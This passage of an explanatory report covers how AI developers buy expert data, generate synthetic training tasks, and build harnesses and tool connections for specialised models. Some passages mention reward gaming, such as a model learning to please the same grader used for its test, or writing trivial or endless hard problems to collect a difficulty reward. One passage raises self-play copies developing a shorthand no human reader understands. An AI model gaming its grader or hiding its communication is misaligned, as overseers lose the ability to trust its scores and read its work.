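The experts' instructions added 29 points on average, partly by redefining a task. A small company's stock market listing is relevant to investors in general but of little interest to Bridgewater, which bets on whole economies. The models did better when they could sort articles into three groups (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant). Software that automatically rewrites prompts added nothing further, and no model reached the 80% that the investors required to trust it.

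Newer models were barely better. Between February and the end of May, the best score with expert prompts rose by one point.

The team then trained its own model, starting with labels bought from vendors whose staff weren't investment experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly, and their reasoning showed that many of the labels were wrong. Asking investors to relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and ran it on the same examples. Where the model disagreed with a label it had trained on, either the example was hard or the label was wrong, and the team sent only these examples to the investors.

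If an investor's time costs $300 an hour and each check takes two minutes, checking 10,000 examples would cost $100,000. If the model's predictions differ from 15% of the labels, checking only those would cost $15,000. However, this method is worse at catching consistent errors than isolated ones. If the vendors' staff marked every small listing as interesting, the model would learn to do the same, and an investor would see none of those examples.

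Such checks are worth paying for. In another study, Bridgewater found that 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in a mathematics dataset were correct. After the team removed these, a 7B Qwen model trained only on wrong answers scored 9% lower on five mathematics tests than one trained on clean data. That is an extreme case, since no vendor gets every label wrong. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a similar model lost only about 4 points when 40% of its scores were reversed.

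The base model was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO improved it greatly but left it below 80%, so Bridgewater made three changes:

- Each batch of training examples came from a single task, and the six tasks took turns. This improved accuracy by 12.1% over mixing the tasks within each batch.
- A different loss, called CISPO, limited how strongly any one token could affect an update, with separate limits for increases and decreases in its probability. This improved accuracy by 10.1% over the original loss.
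- On-policy distillation penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had set a new record on a validation set. This improved accuracy by 3.1% over keeping the untrained base model as the teacher.

The gains can't be added together, because each one compares the team's choice with a different alternative. The finished model scored 84.7% on held-out examples, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5. In 1,000 documents it would make 153 mistakes instead of 218, almost 30% fewer. It cost 13.8 times less to run per task. Bridgewater doesn't say how many labels it used or what the labels and training cost, so readers can't work out how long the savings would take to cover those costs.

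### Can labels capture what experts can't explain?

Bridgewater argues that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, while training on examples lets a model learn the rest. Its investors found the tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. The results partly support this argument, since the trained model outperformed any frontier model given the best instructions the experts could write.

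In the same results, written instructions raised GPT-5.5's score by 29.7 points, and the trained model scored another 6.5 points higher. By this rough measure, more than four-fifths of the improvement came from knowledge that the investors could write down. The exact share means little because the comparison is between different models, but a firm should probably spend a week on its instructions before it pays for any labels.

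The last 6.5 points may not reflect judgement at all. Three of the six tasks involve finding where boilerplate or analysis begins or ends. A model could improve at these by learning a convention, such as whether a disclaimer's heading counts as part of the disclaimer. Bridgewater reports an average over all six tasks, so most of the gain could have come from these three. It also doesn't report giving a frontier model the most similar labelled examples with each document, as Medprompt did with exam questions. That test would show whether the knowledge has to be in the model's parameters or whether examples in the prompt are enough.

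One firm's labels also can't show whether its judgements are good. The model learned to match the judgements of Bridgewater's investors, and another firm's investors might choose different articles. The study doesn't report how often two Bridgewater investors agree with each other. If they agree on only 88% of documents, a score of 84.7% is nearly as high as any model could get, but if they agree on 99%, there is still a lot of room for improvement.

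The evidence that general models are improving slowly covers less than four months of releases. They gained one point in that time, and at that rate a 6.5-point lead would last about two years. But all five models are older than GPT-6-Astra, and nobody has published GPT-6-Astra's score on these tasks.

### Does the supply have to keep growing?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sees the market for expert data as a sign that models can't learn on the job as people do. Developers pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas a person doesn't need to rehearse every program in advance. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn on the job too, which would make the purchases pointless, or they won't, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he means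 something like a system that could fully automate 95% of knowledge work.

He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the present approach to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies building those systems paid experts to help turn their reasoning into rules. Now companies pay experts for thousands of examples of that reasoning and train a model to imitate them.

Patel's best example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that building a training set for each such task would cost more than it saved, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and her job includes many other small tasks like this one. If he is right, specialised systems will keep improving only as fast as people can produce new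 training material, and specialising a model for much ordinary work will never be worthwhile.

Bridgewater's study fits half of this argument. New general models weren't picking up the firm's judgement, so the firm had to teach them. But Bridgewater built a training set for one small, firm-specific task and judged the result good enough for daily use. Whether that pays depends largely on volume. A model that filters every document a large investment firm receives can recover a cost that would be too high for a model used only on one biologist's slides.

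Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expect developers to need much more expert work per task. They run Mechanize, which builds environments, so they have an interest in the answer. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a developer uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computing. Buying a $100 task instead of a $1,000 one would reduce the total only from $3,400 to $2,500, so the cheaper task is the better purchase only if the model learns at least 74% as much from it. They therefore predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and would increasingly rely on full-time specialists who spend months on the work. They also thought that within a few years tasks might be as elaborate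 as running a mock online shop.

The direction of this argument is convincing, but the amount depends heavily on the number of attempts per task. Harvey made eight, for which the same calculation gives $60 a run and $300 over five runs. A $1,000 task would then cost more than three times as much as the computing. The prices that Barber and Denain collected were also mostly below the prediction, although the year hadn't yet passed.

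One reply to Patel is that a developer has to teach a skill only once for every user to benefit. Even if models could learn Excel on the job, millions of copies would each have to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 tasks in the US government's list of occupations and finds that public tests of AI agents cover 924 of them. If each of the other 17,873 needed one environment, with a $20,000 copy of the software and 200 training tasks at $1,000 each, a rough estimate of the total cost would be about $3.9 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so a large developer could afford to do this once. The actual cost could be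 lower, because many of the listed tasks overlap or involve physical work, or higher, if 200 training tasks aren't enough.

The cost is much harder to justify for skills that only one company uses, because that company would have to pay the full $2.2 million for ten such environments. This seems affordable for a bank but not for the manufacturer that signs 5,000 contracts a year. Bridgewater's approach, which needed labels but no simulated software, is probably a better model for most firms.

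High spending can also be a sign of high returns. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. A company that gets a large improvement from each environment would want more of them, and satisfied customers could explain Mercor's growth. But Mercor would also grow if each improvement needed more expert work than the last. We can't tell which explanation is right from total spending alone. Developers would need to publish how much performance they gain per dollar of expert data, and how that changes from one model to the next.

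Patel also thinks the purchases show what developers believe. If they expected to automate AI research soon and have the automated researchers solve the rest, they wouldn't need to teach models to make a consultant's slides. But developers might do this simply because consultants will pay for it now. One reader of his essay suggested that enough varied environments might eventually teach models a general ability to handle unfamiliar work, much as pretraining on varied text taught them general knowledge. Transfer has been uneven so far, which gives this idea only limited support.

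Mercor expects its mix of customers to change. According to 茄子, it forecasts that foundation model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from other AI companies and large businesses. Foody says an agent needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it. The forecast comes from investor material, but it suggests Mercor expects company-specific knowledge to be the more lasting source of demand.

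### Work that no program can check

Experts are hardest to replace where no program can tell good work from bad. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, where progress has been fast. In their first tests, frontier agents did open-ended research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

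One round of tests can show a gap but not whether it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. Other results in this field are mixed. Tenet and Thomson both improved at legal work that no program can grade, but Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment showed that higher rubric scores don't always mean better work.

If the gap does grow, developers will need experts to supply more than extra tasks like the current ones, because training against a rubric doesn't cover what the rubric leaves out. An experienced lawyer reading the whole memo might notice that it gives bad advice even though it covers all 50 points. At half an hour per memo and $600 an hour, her review would cost $300. Reviewing the 10,000 or more attempts in one pass through Tenet's training data would cost at least $3 million, so developers can afford this kind of judgement for only a small sample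 of a model's work.

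## Can synthetic data replace human-made data?

Paying experts to write every example or mark every attempt is too expensive, so developers also train models on synthetic data. A model can produce a thousand supplier contracts in an afternoon, along with questions and answers about them. But a model learns nothing new from its own output alone. Synthetic data helps when something else adds information, such as a stronger model, a program that checks answers, a collection of real documents or a person who removes bad examples.

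Suppose the contract assistant calculates the last day for giving notice correctly 40% of the time. If it answers 1,000 questions and trains on all its answers, 600 of them are wrong and there is no reason to expect it to improve. Suppose instead that a program checks the answers first, accepting 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 380 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the checker alone raises the correct share of the training set from 40% to 86%.

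### Examples from a stronger model

In distillation, the new information comes from the teacher. This helps a small model, but the best model has no better teacher to learn from. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation for Thomson partly because a student usually can't surpass its teacher. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) argues more generally that model-written training data is limited by the ability of the model that writes it.

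A program that checks the teacher's work can raise that limit somewhat. If it discards the teacher's mistakes, the student trains on better work than the teacher produces on average. The teacher still has to get each kind of problem right some of the time, because otherwise the program has no correct work to keep.

### Reusing a model's own successes

The same filtering works without a teacher. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer trains it on the best attempts. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how this helped with due diligence, where lawyers look for risks in a company's documents before a sale. One task can involve 80 million tokens of documents, far more than a model can read at once.

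Harvey gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a harness in which a main agent searches the documents with code and hands parts of the review to other agents. The model met 46.1% of the rubric criteria, slightly above the best result with an ordinary harness (43.8%). Harvey then trained GLM-5.2 on the model's own most thorough attempts, and the score rose to 60.1%.

Most of this gain came from correcting GLM-5.2's habit of delegating too little of the review. The model could already delegate well, since it had done so in the attempts Harvey kept. Harvey's selection only determined which attempts it learned to imitate. The method is therefore better suited to a model that performs inconsistently than to one that lacks the necessary knowledge.

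### Problems a model sets itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write and solve its own problems. Every problem is built from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 3 gives an output of 11 for an input of 4. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that gives 11, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs.

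Training repeats the following steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program twice, to check that it works and gives the same output each time.
3. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for writing problems of suitable difficulty.

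The reward for writing a problem is the share of attempts at it that fail, or zero if they all fail. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7B model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests, compared with 48.6 for the best model trained on problems that people had collected. But those two models started from different versions of Qwen. The table compares models with the same starting point. (The 46.8 combines the starting scores with the gains the paper reports.)

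| Base model | Before training | Self-set problems | Best result with human-curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Training on self-set problems gave clearly better results than training on collected ones with the coding model, and slightly worse results with the other two. The runs used different methods and amounts of training, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result is impressive for a method that needs no collected problems. The coding model's mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on Python puzzles. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3B parameters, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B.

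The new information here comes from Python, which shows the model what a program really does, so the model can learn only what running code reveals. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a person with only a Python interpreter could master the language but would never learn how people build an accounting system. The method would work even less well for law, because no interpreter can run a contract and report what happens.

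### Bugs in real software

Wei and colleagues therefore gave their model real programs to practise on. One copy of a 32B model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, introduces a bug and removes the tests that would reveal it. Another copy is then given those tests and has to repair the program. Both share the same parameters and learn together.

Automatic checks reject unsuitable bugs. For example, some tests must pass before the change and fail after it, and every changed file must contribute to the failure. With s again as the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid bug is

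r = 1 − 1.8s

or −0.8 when s is 0 or 1. If one attempt in eight repairs the bug, the reward is 0.78, and if four do, it is 0.1. So the model gains most from writing bugs that it can fix about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

This study's comparison with human-made tasks is unusually fair. A second model was trained from the same base model, with the same software projects, settings and number of steps, but it learned from problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. On two tests of real software problems, the self-play model stayed ahead of this second model throughout training. It finished 10.4 points above the base model on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points above it on SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the steady lead on both tests is better evidence than the gap at any one point in training.

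The model seems to have benefited from new bugs throughout training. Training it only to repair bugs left over from earlier runs worked less well. Basing the reward for a bug on its difficulty made almost no difference, probably because eight attempts give only a noisy estimate of how hard a bug is.

However, this doesn't show that a model can do without human-made data. People wrote the projects and their tests, and the most effective way to create bugs was to delete code and also undo changes from the projects' histories, which record mistakes programmers made. The experiment saved a lot of labour by removing the need for people to describe and label problems, but it still depended on decades of free human work.

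### Building whole environments

Models can build whole environments as well as single problems. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a typical method. Agents propose tasks based on realistic situations, remove duplicates and poor ideas, build each environment and its checking program, have another model attempt the task, and fix whatever goes wrong.

Synthetic training environments can be very cheap to generate. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four methods. To produce 100 working environments, each method needed 194 to 210 candidate tasks and 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that is about 34 to 43 cents per environment, while developers usually pay $200 to $2,000 for an expert-made task. The generated tasks may be much simpler, though, so they aren't necessarily better value.

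*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built 5,465 business environments from reusable parts: software applications, public datasets, actions such as paying an invoice, and business rules such as requiring approval above $10,000. Combining these parts at random produced a usable plan only 13–14% of the time. The team therefore had an agent read public workflow templates and operating procedures, then varied the plans it found there.

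The team also tests that each checking program rejects the starting state, accepts a known solution, and detects when that solution omits a necessary step. A capable model then attempts the task eight times. If it never succeeds, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Repairing a fault in a shared part helps every later environment that uses that part. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%.

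The table shows scores on AutomationBench, an outside test with 600 tasks in areas such as finance and human resources.

| Base model | Training on LegoEnv | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 40.3% |

Fine-tuning on this data beat fine-tuning on data from four other public generation methods by 37% to 87% at the same budget. But it used a teacher's successful attempts, so part of the gain came from the teacher. In reinforcement learning, where the environments supplied only tasks and scores, the gain was 2.7 points. It is probably real, though, because the score rose in all six business areas. The base model was also stronger, so it may have had less to learn from tasks like these.

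Some training environments can be built without a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* generated fictional worlds entirely from rules and used them to train agents to search for information. A model can't answer questions about an invented world from memory, so it has to learn to search. The rules also provide exact answers to the questions. According to the paper, human-made material still adds richer language and better coverage of the fields people want to test.

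### Studying a law firm's archive

Suppose the legal department wants an assistant that knows all its past contracts. Generating data cannot create more history, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) notes in its page on a talk from the AI company Engram. But a model can use more computing to study the existing documents, by writing questions about them, answering with the documents in view, and training until it can answer without them.

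Eyuboglu's *Lightweight and general-purpose language model memories via self-study* presents an earlier version of this idea. A model normally stores a large set of intermediate numbers for every document in its prompt. Eyuboglu's team trained a much smaller set in advance, which used 39 times less memory and let the model produce text 26 times faster with the same abilities.

In August 2026, Harvey and Engram tried a related method on an invented law firm called Calderwood & Harkness, whose construction is described in *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026). Each of the firm's 266 client matters begins as a specification of about 1,000 tokens, which might state that a sale had a 10% escrow or that a lawsuit settled. A program then uses models to turn each specification into 10 to 200 documents. The archive has 9,288 files and 108 million tokens.

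The specifications make it easy to write difficult questions, such as a request for every past sale with a particular combination of terms. The correct answer comes from the specifications, which the tested model never sees. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met about half the criteria on the 250 tasks and took at least five minutes per task. They usually reasoned well about what they found but stopped searching too early. Neither completed any task that required finding a long list of items.

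Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B to work with this archive. The model explored the files, wrote 1 million tokens of organised notes and was trained on data it had generated, using distillation and reinforcement learning. According to Harvey, the share of criteria met rose by more than 15% and the share of tasks completed by nearly 10%. The model used 58% fewer tokens and was competitive with leading frontier models at a 90% lower cost per query. More study improved its answers and reduced the tokens it needed, while having Opus 4.8 reason for longer used more tokens and improved answers less.

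The archive supplied the facts, and the self-generated practice only helped the model absorb and find them. This is a more promising use of synthetic data than asking a model to invent expertise. But the 90% saving is per query, and a firm first has to pay for the studying, then update the model as new matters arrive.

The main weakness is that the archive itself is synthetic. Every important fact started in a tidy specification, and the program tied it to particular documents. A real archive has missing emails and unsigned drafts, and lawyers may disagree about what a deal meant. Engram also helped build the test before training a model for it. A trial at a real firm, using questions its lawyers had already had to answer, would be much stronger evidence.

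### How synthetic data goes wrong

Errors can build up when one model writes training data for the next. If each round spoiled 5% of the remaining correct material, only 77% would be correct after five rounds. Rare material can also disappear by chance. Suppose one contract in 1,000 has an unusual customs clause, and a model that imitates contracts perfectly writes 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none has the clause, and a new model trained only on those contracts would have no example of it to learn from. Researchers call the long-run result model collapse. Keeping the original documents in the training mix largely avoids this, and checking each round's output slows the build-up of errors.

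LegoEnv shows how mistakes can also spread across tasks that share parts. Before repairs, the model that tested the environments couldn't solve 28.4% of them, and a few shared causes accounted for most of the failures. Reusable parts reduce the work of generating tasks. They can copy one mistake into hundreds of tasks, but a single repair can also fix hundreds.

Variety can shrink even if every task is valid. When Wei and colleagues asked their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked worst. They also note that, in theory, a model rewarded for difficult problems could keep setting longer and longer multiplications, which would always be hard enough but would teach it little else. To prevent this, they recommend drawing on many different real projects and limiting how far the problem-writing model drifts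 from its original instructions.

Graders can make the same mistakes as the model that made the task. *CUA-Gym* (2026) warns that if one agent builds a task and writes its grader, the grader tends to check whether the work followed the agent's own steps. For example, an agent that builds a task about recording a renewal date in a spreadsheet might accept the date only in the cell it used itself, even though another cell would do. In *CUA-Gym*, a separate agent writes the grader without seeing the builder's files. This reduces the problem, but two agents based on similar models may still misunderstand the instruction in the same way.

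*MintAct* (2026) describes about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated environments. The model judge that verifies completed tasks also supplies the training reward, so any mistake it makes consistently would affect both the verification and the reward. MintAct's team also made tests from the same kind of generated environment, so high scores on those tests are weaker evidence than LegoEnv's gains on AutomationBench, which another team built.

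Finally, generated tasks may differ from real work. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a method that reduces a real data-analysis task to its basic structure, then generates new data from a hidden rule plus noise. The resulting tasks have exact answers and are quick to test, but real data rarely follows one rule, and analysts spend much of their time finding problems in the data.

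Training on unrealistic tasks can still help, as the mathematics gains from Python puzzles show, but its benefits are hard to predict. After training on LegoEnv, Qwen3.5-27B did much better on AutomationBench but fell from 63.3% to 54.1% on a test of using tools over several turns. Qwen3.6-27B didn't show this drop. Forgetting might explain the difference, but a developer still can't assume that training on generated office tasks will improve all office work.

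### What people still supply

The table sums up the division of labour in these projects by type of work.

| Type of work | What models and programs can generate | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics | Problems, bugs and checked answers | Real software, and descriptions of what users want |
| Routine office work | Simulated applications, tasks and graders | Real procedures and records, and demonstrations |
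| Professional advice | Fictional case files and first drafts of tasks | Rubrics, corrections and judgements of quality |
| Work specific to one firm | Notes and practice questions about its archive | The archive itself, and decisions nobody wrote down |

Human input is becoming least necessary in programming, because running a program usually shows whether it works. Even there, Wei and colleagues advise against using self-play to improve how a model writes for people. Two copies of a model could develop an efficient shorthand that no human reader would understand. A client has to be able to understand a legal memo, so training a model for legal work must regularly involve human writing and readers.

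In office work, a small amount of human effort can now produce much more training material than before. *Fara-1.5* (2026) used recordings of people working in applications such as email and calendars to help build six simulated ones. A model then generated the tasks from a few human-written examples for each category. *EnvHarness* (2026) also saves effort by varying existing environments while keeping the graders people built for them. But *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes improving training environments as a process that is still largely manual.

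Developers can also choose more carefully what to ask experts for. Chen and colleagues directed the experts who worked on Thomson towards subjects with little existing training data. A common way to find such subjects is to convert each example into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that similar examples lie close together, and then look for sparse areas. If 20,000 examples concern renewal terms and 40 concern customs duties, an expert's next hour is probably better spent on customs. Some areas are sparse only because nobody needs the work, so developers should also check what customers ask for.

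Harvey similarly used synthetic and public data to train a model for a product that extracts facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time, building the data around tasks on which frontier models did poorly. The version of GLM-5.2 trained on this data beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost.

For professional work, experts are moving towards writing rubrics and reviewing, but Tenet still needed them to create datasets as well as correct synthetic ones. Each hour of their time now supports more training than it would if they wrote every example. Developers may not buy fewer hours, though, because cheaper training material also makes it worthwhile to train models for more kinds of work.

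Demonstrations may remain valuable for even longer. In the fastest of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. AI companies spend billions on synthetic data but still pay people to record their screens while doing tasks that are difficult for the models. The scenario is meant for testing policies, not forecasting, but it is a reasonable guess about where human data would matter last. If a model always fails at a task, it produces no successful attempts to select for training, so the demonstrations have to come from another source.

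## Does each field need its own tools and software connections?

Besides training data, a specialist model needs access to the software used for the work. The contract assistant may recognise an unreasonable liability cap, but it can't compare the cap with the contract's value until someone connects it to the purchasing database. The second half of the dispute over effort is about whether firms will always have to pay for such connections.

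### How a model calls a tool

A language model only writes text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out its requests. The harness first adds each tool's name, purpose and required inputs to the prompt. To look up a contract's value, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `get_contract_value(contract_id=4417)`. The harness recognises the format, checks that the assistant has permission, queries the database and adds the result to the conversation. It then runs the model again on the conversation so far, and the model either requests another tool or writes its answer.

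Between calls, a harness also keeps track of intermediate results, recovers from errors and decides when to stop, according to *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026). Harnesses can do each of these jobs in different ways. If the database doesn't respond, one harness might try again and another might show the model the error message. If the conversation gets too long, the harness might delete old search results or have the model summarise them.

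The model keeps nothing in mind between steps, so the harness has to send the whole conversation each time. If the first prompt has P tokens and every step adds a more, n steps use

nP + a·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With P at 5,000 and a at 1,000, a 20-step task uses 290,000 tokens and a 40-step task uses 980,000, so doubling the steps more than triples the reading. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of all tokens were input. Providers charge less for input than for output, but Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites an estimate that input still makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical session. A harness that finds the right contract in 5 steps instead of 20 can therefore save a lot of money without improving the answer.

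Tool descriptions are part of P, so every unused tool raises the cost of every step. Extra tools can also lead the model to make mistakes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test by the web company Vercel in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80% to 100%.

Stronger and weaker models make different mistakes with tools. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which has 580 scenarios, the best combination of model and software scored 74.8%. In more than half of their errors, the stronger models failed to make a tool call that the task required. The weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. Automatic checks in the software recovered about a fifth of the failures and wrongly interfered only 0.5% of the time, so some of these mistakes can be fixed outside the model.

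### Three ways into a firm's software

The traditional method is a custom connection. A programmer uses the purchasing software's programming interface to write a function for each thing the assistant should be able to do. A function can be very narrow, for example returning a contract's value but never changing it. The firm pays for every function, and pays again when the software's maker changes the interface.

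The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a shared standard for these connections. An MCP server for the purchasing software is a small program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. Any harness that supports MCP can use it. Connecting 5 AI products to 20 programs then takes 20 servers and 5 harnesses, instead of 100 separate connections, and the software's maker may supply the server. But MCP only standardises how a harness finds and calls the tools. The firm still has to work out whether "contract value" includes tax and who is allowed to see it.

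Plain MCP tools can be enough for a strong model on routine work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% on handling a company's equipment budget requests with a simple prompt and unmodified MCP tools.

The model can also operate the screen as a person does. The harness sends a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as clicking a button or typing a date, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. This works even with old programs that have no programming interface, and nobody has to build a connection. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of fairly short desktop tasks, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% and the best agent system completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

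Longer tasks are much harder. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 of them, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a visa application. They take people a median of 1.6 hours and require about 318 actions on average, compared with about 30 in the older test. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, all of which a system must pass to complete the task. The table shows results up to late November 2026 from Steel.dev's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2*.

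| System | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 (run by Snorkel AI) | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (run by Snorkel AI) | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |

The ranking is approximate, because the developers ran many of these tests themselves on different versions of the benchmark, and Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. The gap between the columns is more informative. An expense claim with the wrong amount might pass 26 of 27 checkpoints, but the accounts department would still reject it.

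Length alone could explain most of the difference between the two tests. If a model completes 86% of 30-step tasks, and a fatal mistake is equally likely at every step, it will complete about 20% of 318-step tasks (0.86^(318/30)). The best systems do somewhat better. A custom function that replaces thirty clicks with one call removes most of the opportunities for error, so software connections may remain worthwhile even for a model that uses a mouse very well.

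Operating the screen is also slow and expensive, though this is changing quickly. GPT-5.5's run cost about $2,750, or $25 per task and nearly $200 per completed task. Simular's agent costs $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. That is close to what a firm would pay a $35-an-hour employee for 1.6 hours, but it excludes the cost of checking which 28% of the tasks the agent completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

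The budget requests were far simpler than the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so these results don't show how the three methods compare on the same work. Harvey's harness comparison on APEX Agents comes closer. The test's maker, Mercor, gives models the files and tools through MCP servers. Harvey instead let them work on the files directly by typing commands. This raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5% and Fable 5's by 7.7%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2%. Harvey also replaced the loop that runs the model, so the score changes don't measure the effect of MCP alone. They suggest, though, that no single way of providing tools suits every model.

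### Does the improvement come from the harness or the training?

Many specialised systems have both a new harness and extra training, and published scores often combine the effects of the two. Harvey's due-diligence work partly separates them. The best result in an ordinary harness met 43.8% of the criteria. In the new harness, GLM-5.2 met 46.1% before the extra training and 60.1% after it.

On these figures, training contributed 14 points and the harness 2.3. But the 43.8% was the best result among all the baselines, so the harness may have helped GLM-5.2 by more than 2.3 points. The two effects also depend on each other, because the model could learn to delegate more only in a harness that had other agents to delegate to. To separate them, Harvey would also need to train GLM-5.2 in an ordinary harness.

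Harvey draws a similar lesson from its review-table product, which extracts facts from thousands of documents. It credits the model's better answers and citations to training it inside the product's harness, the way Cursor trained Composer 2. The model learned to use the product's search results, follow its required answer format, and decline questions that didn't apply to a document. But Harvey doesn't report results for a version trained outside the harness, so its choice of training data could explain much of the improvement.

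Two Stanford students ran a more complete comparison in 2026, using Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. They built a legal harness that identifies the type of task, ties each statement to a source document, makes the model record its findings before drafting, and sends faulty sections back for repair. The plain harness supplies the documents and validates the output but does no legal planning. The table shows the share of criteria met on 188 held-out tasks.

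| Model | Plain harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extra training | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on attempts made in the legal harness | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after reinforcement learning | 67.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 85.5% | 75.6% |

The legal harness added almost 29 points without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning the model to imitate its own work in that harness preserved none of the gain once the harness was removed, but reinforcement learning in the plain harness recovered nearly all of it. A firm could use either the legal harness or reinforcement learning, and the trained model would avoid the cost of running the harness's extra steps on every task.

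The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded both the reinforcement-learning training and the test, so some of the 27-point gain could come from learning to produce answers that this model scores highly. Even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-9B didn't fully complete a single task.

GPT-5.5 scored 10 points lower in the legal harness. The students developed the harness over about 200 rounds of automated search with the small model, so the harness probably made GPT-5.5 follow steps it didn't need. A company that builds detailed procedures around today's model may have to remove them when it switches to a better one.

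In a December 2026 banking experiment, Nambiar adapted the prompt to each model and tested the results at three budget levels. The experiment suggests that instructions have the same problem. A bank would have to repeat some of this adapting and testing with every new model, and the reported running costs don't include that work.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If GPT-5.5's result is typical, specialised harnesses will matter less as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested one version of this idea on programming and similar work. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models with two general ones, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simpler one, lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model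 gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the time a person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. Neither company's harness, Claude Code or Codex, clearly extended it. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result.

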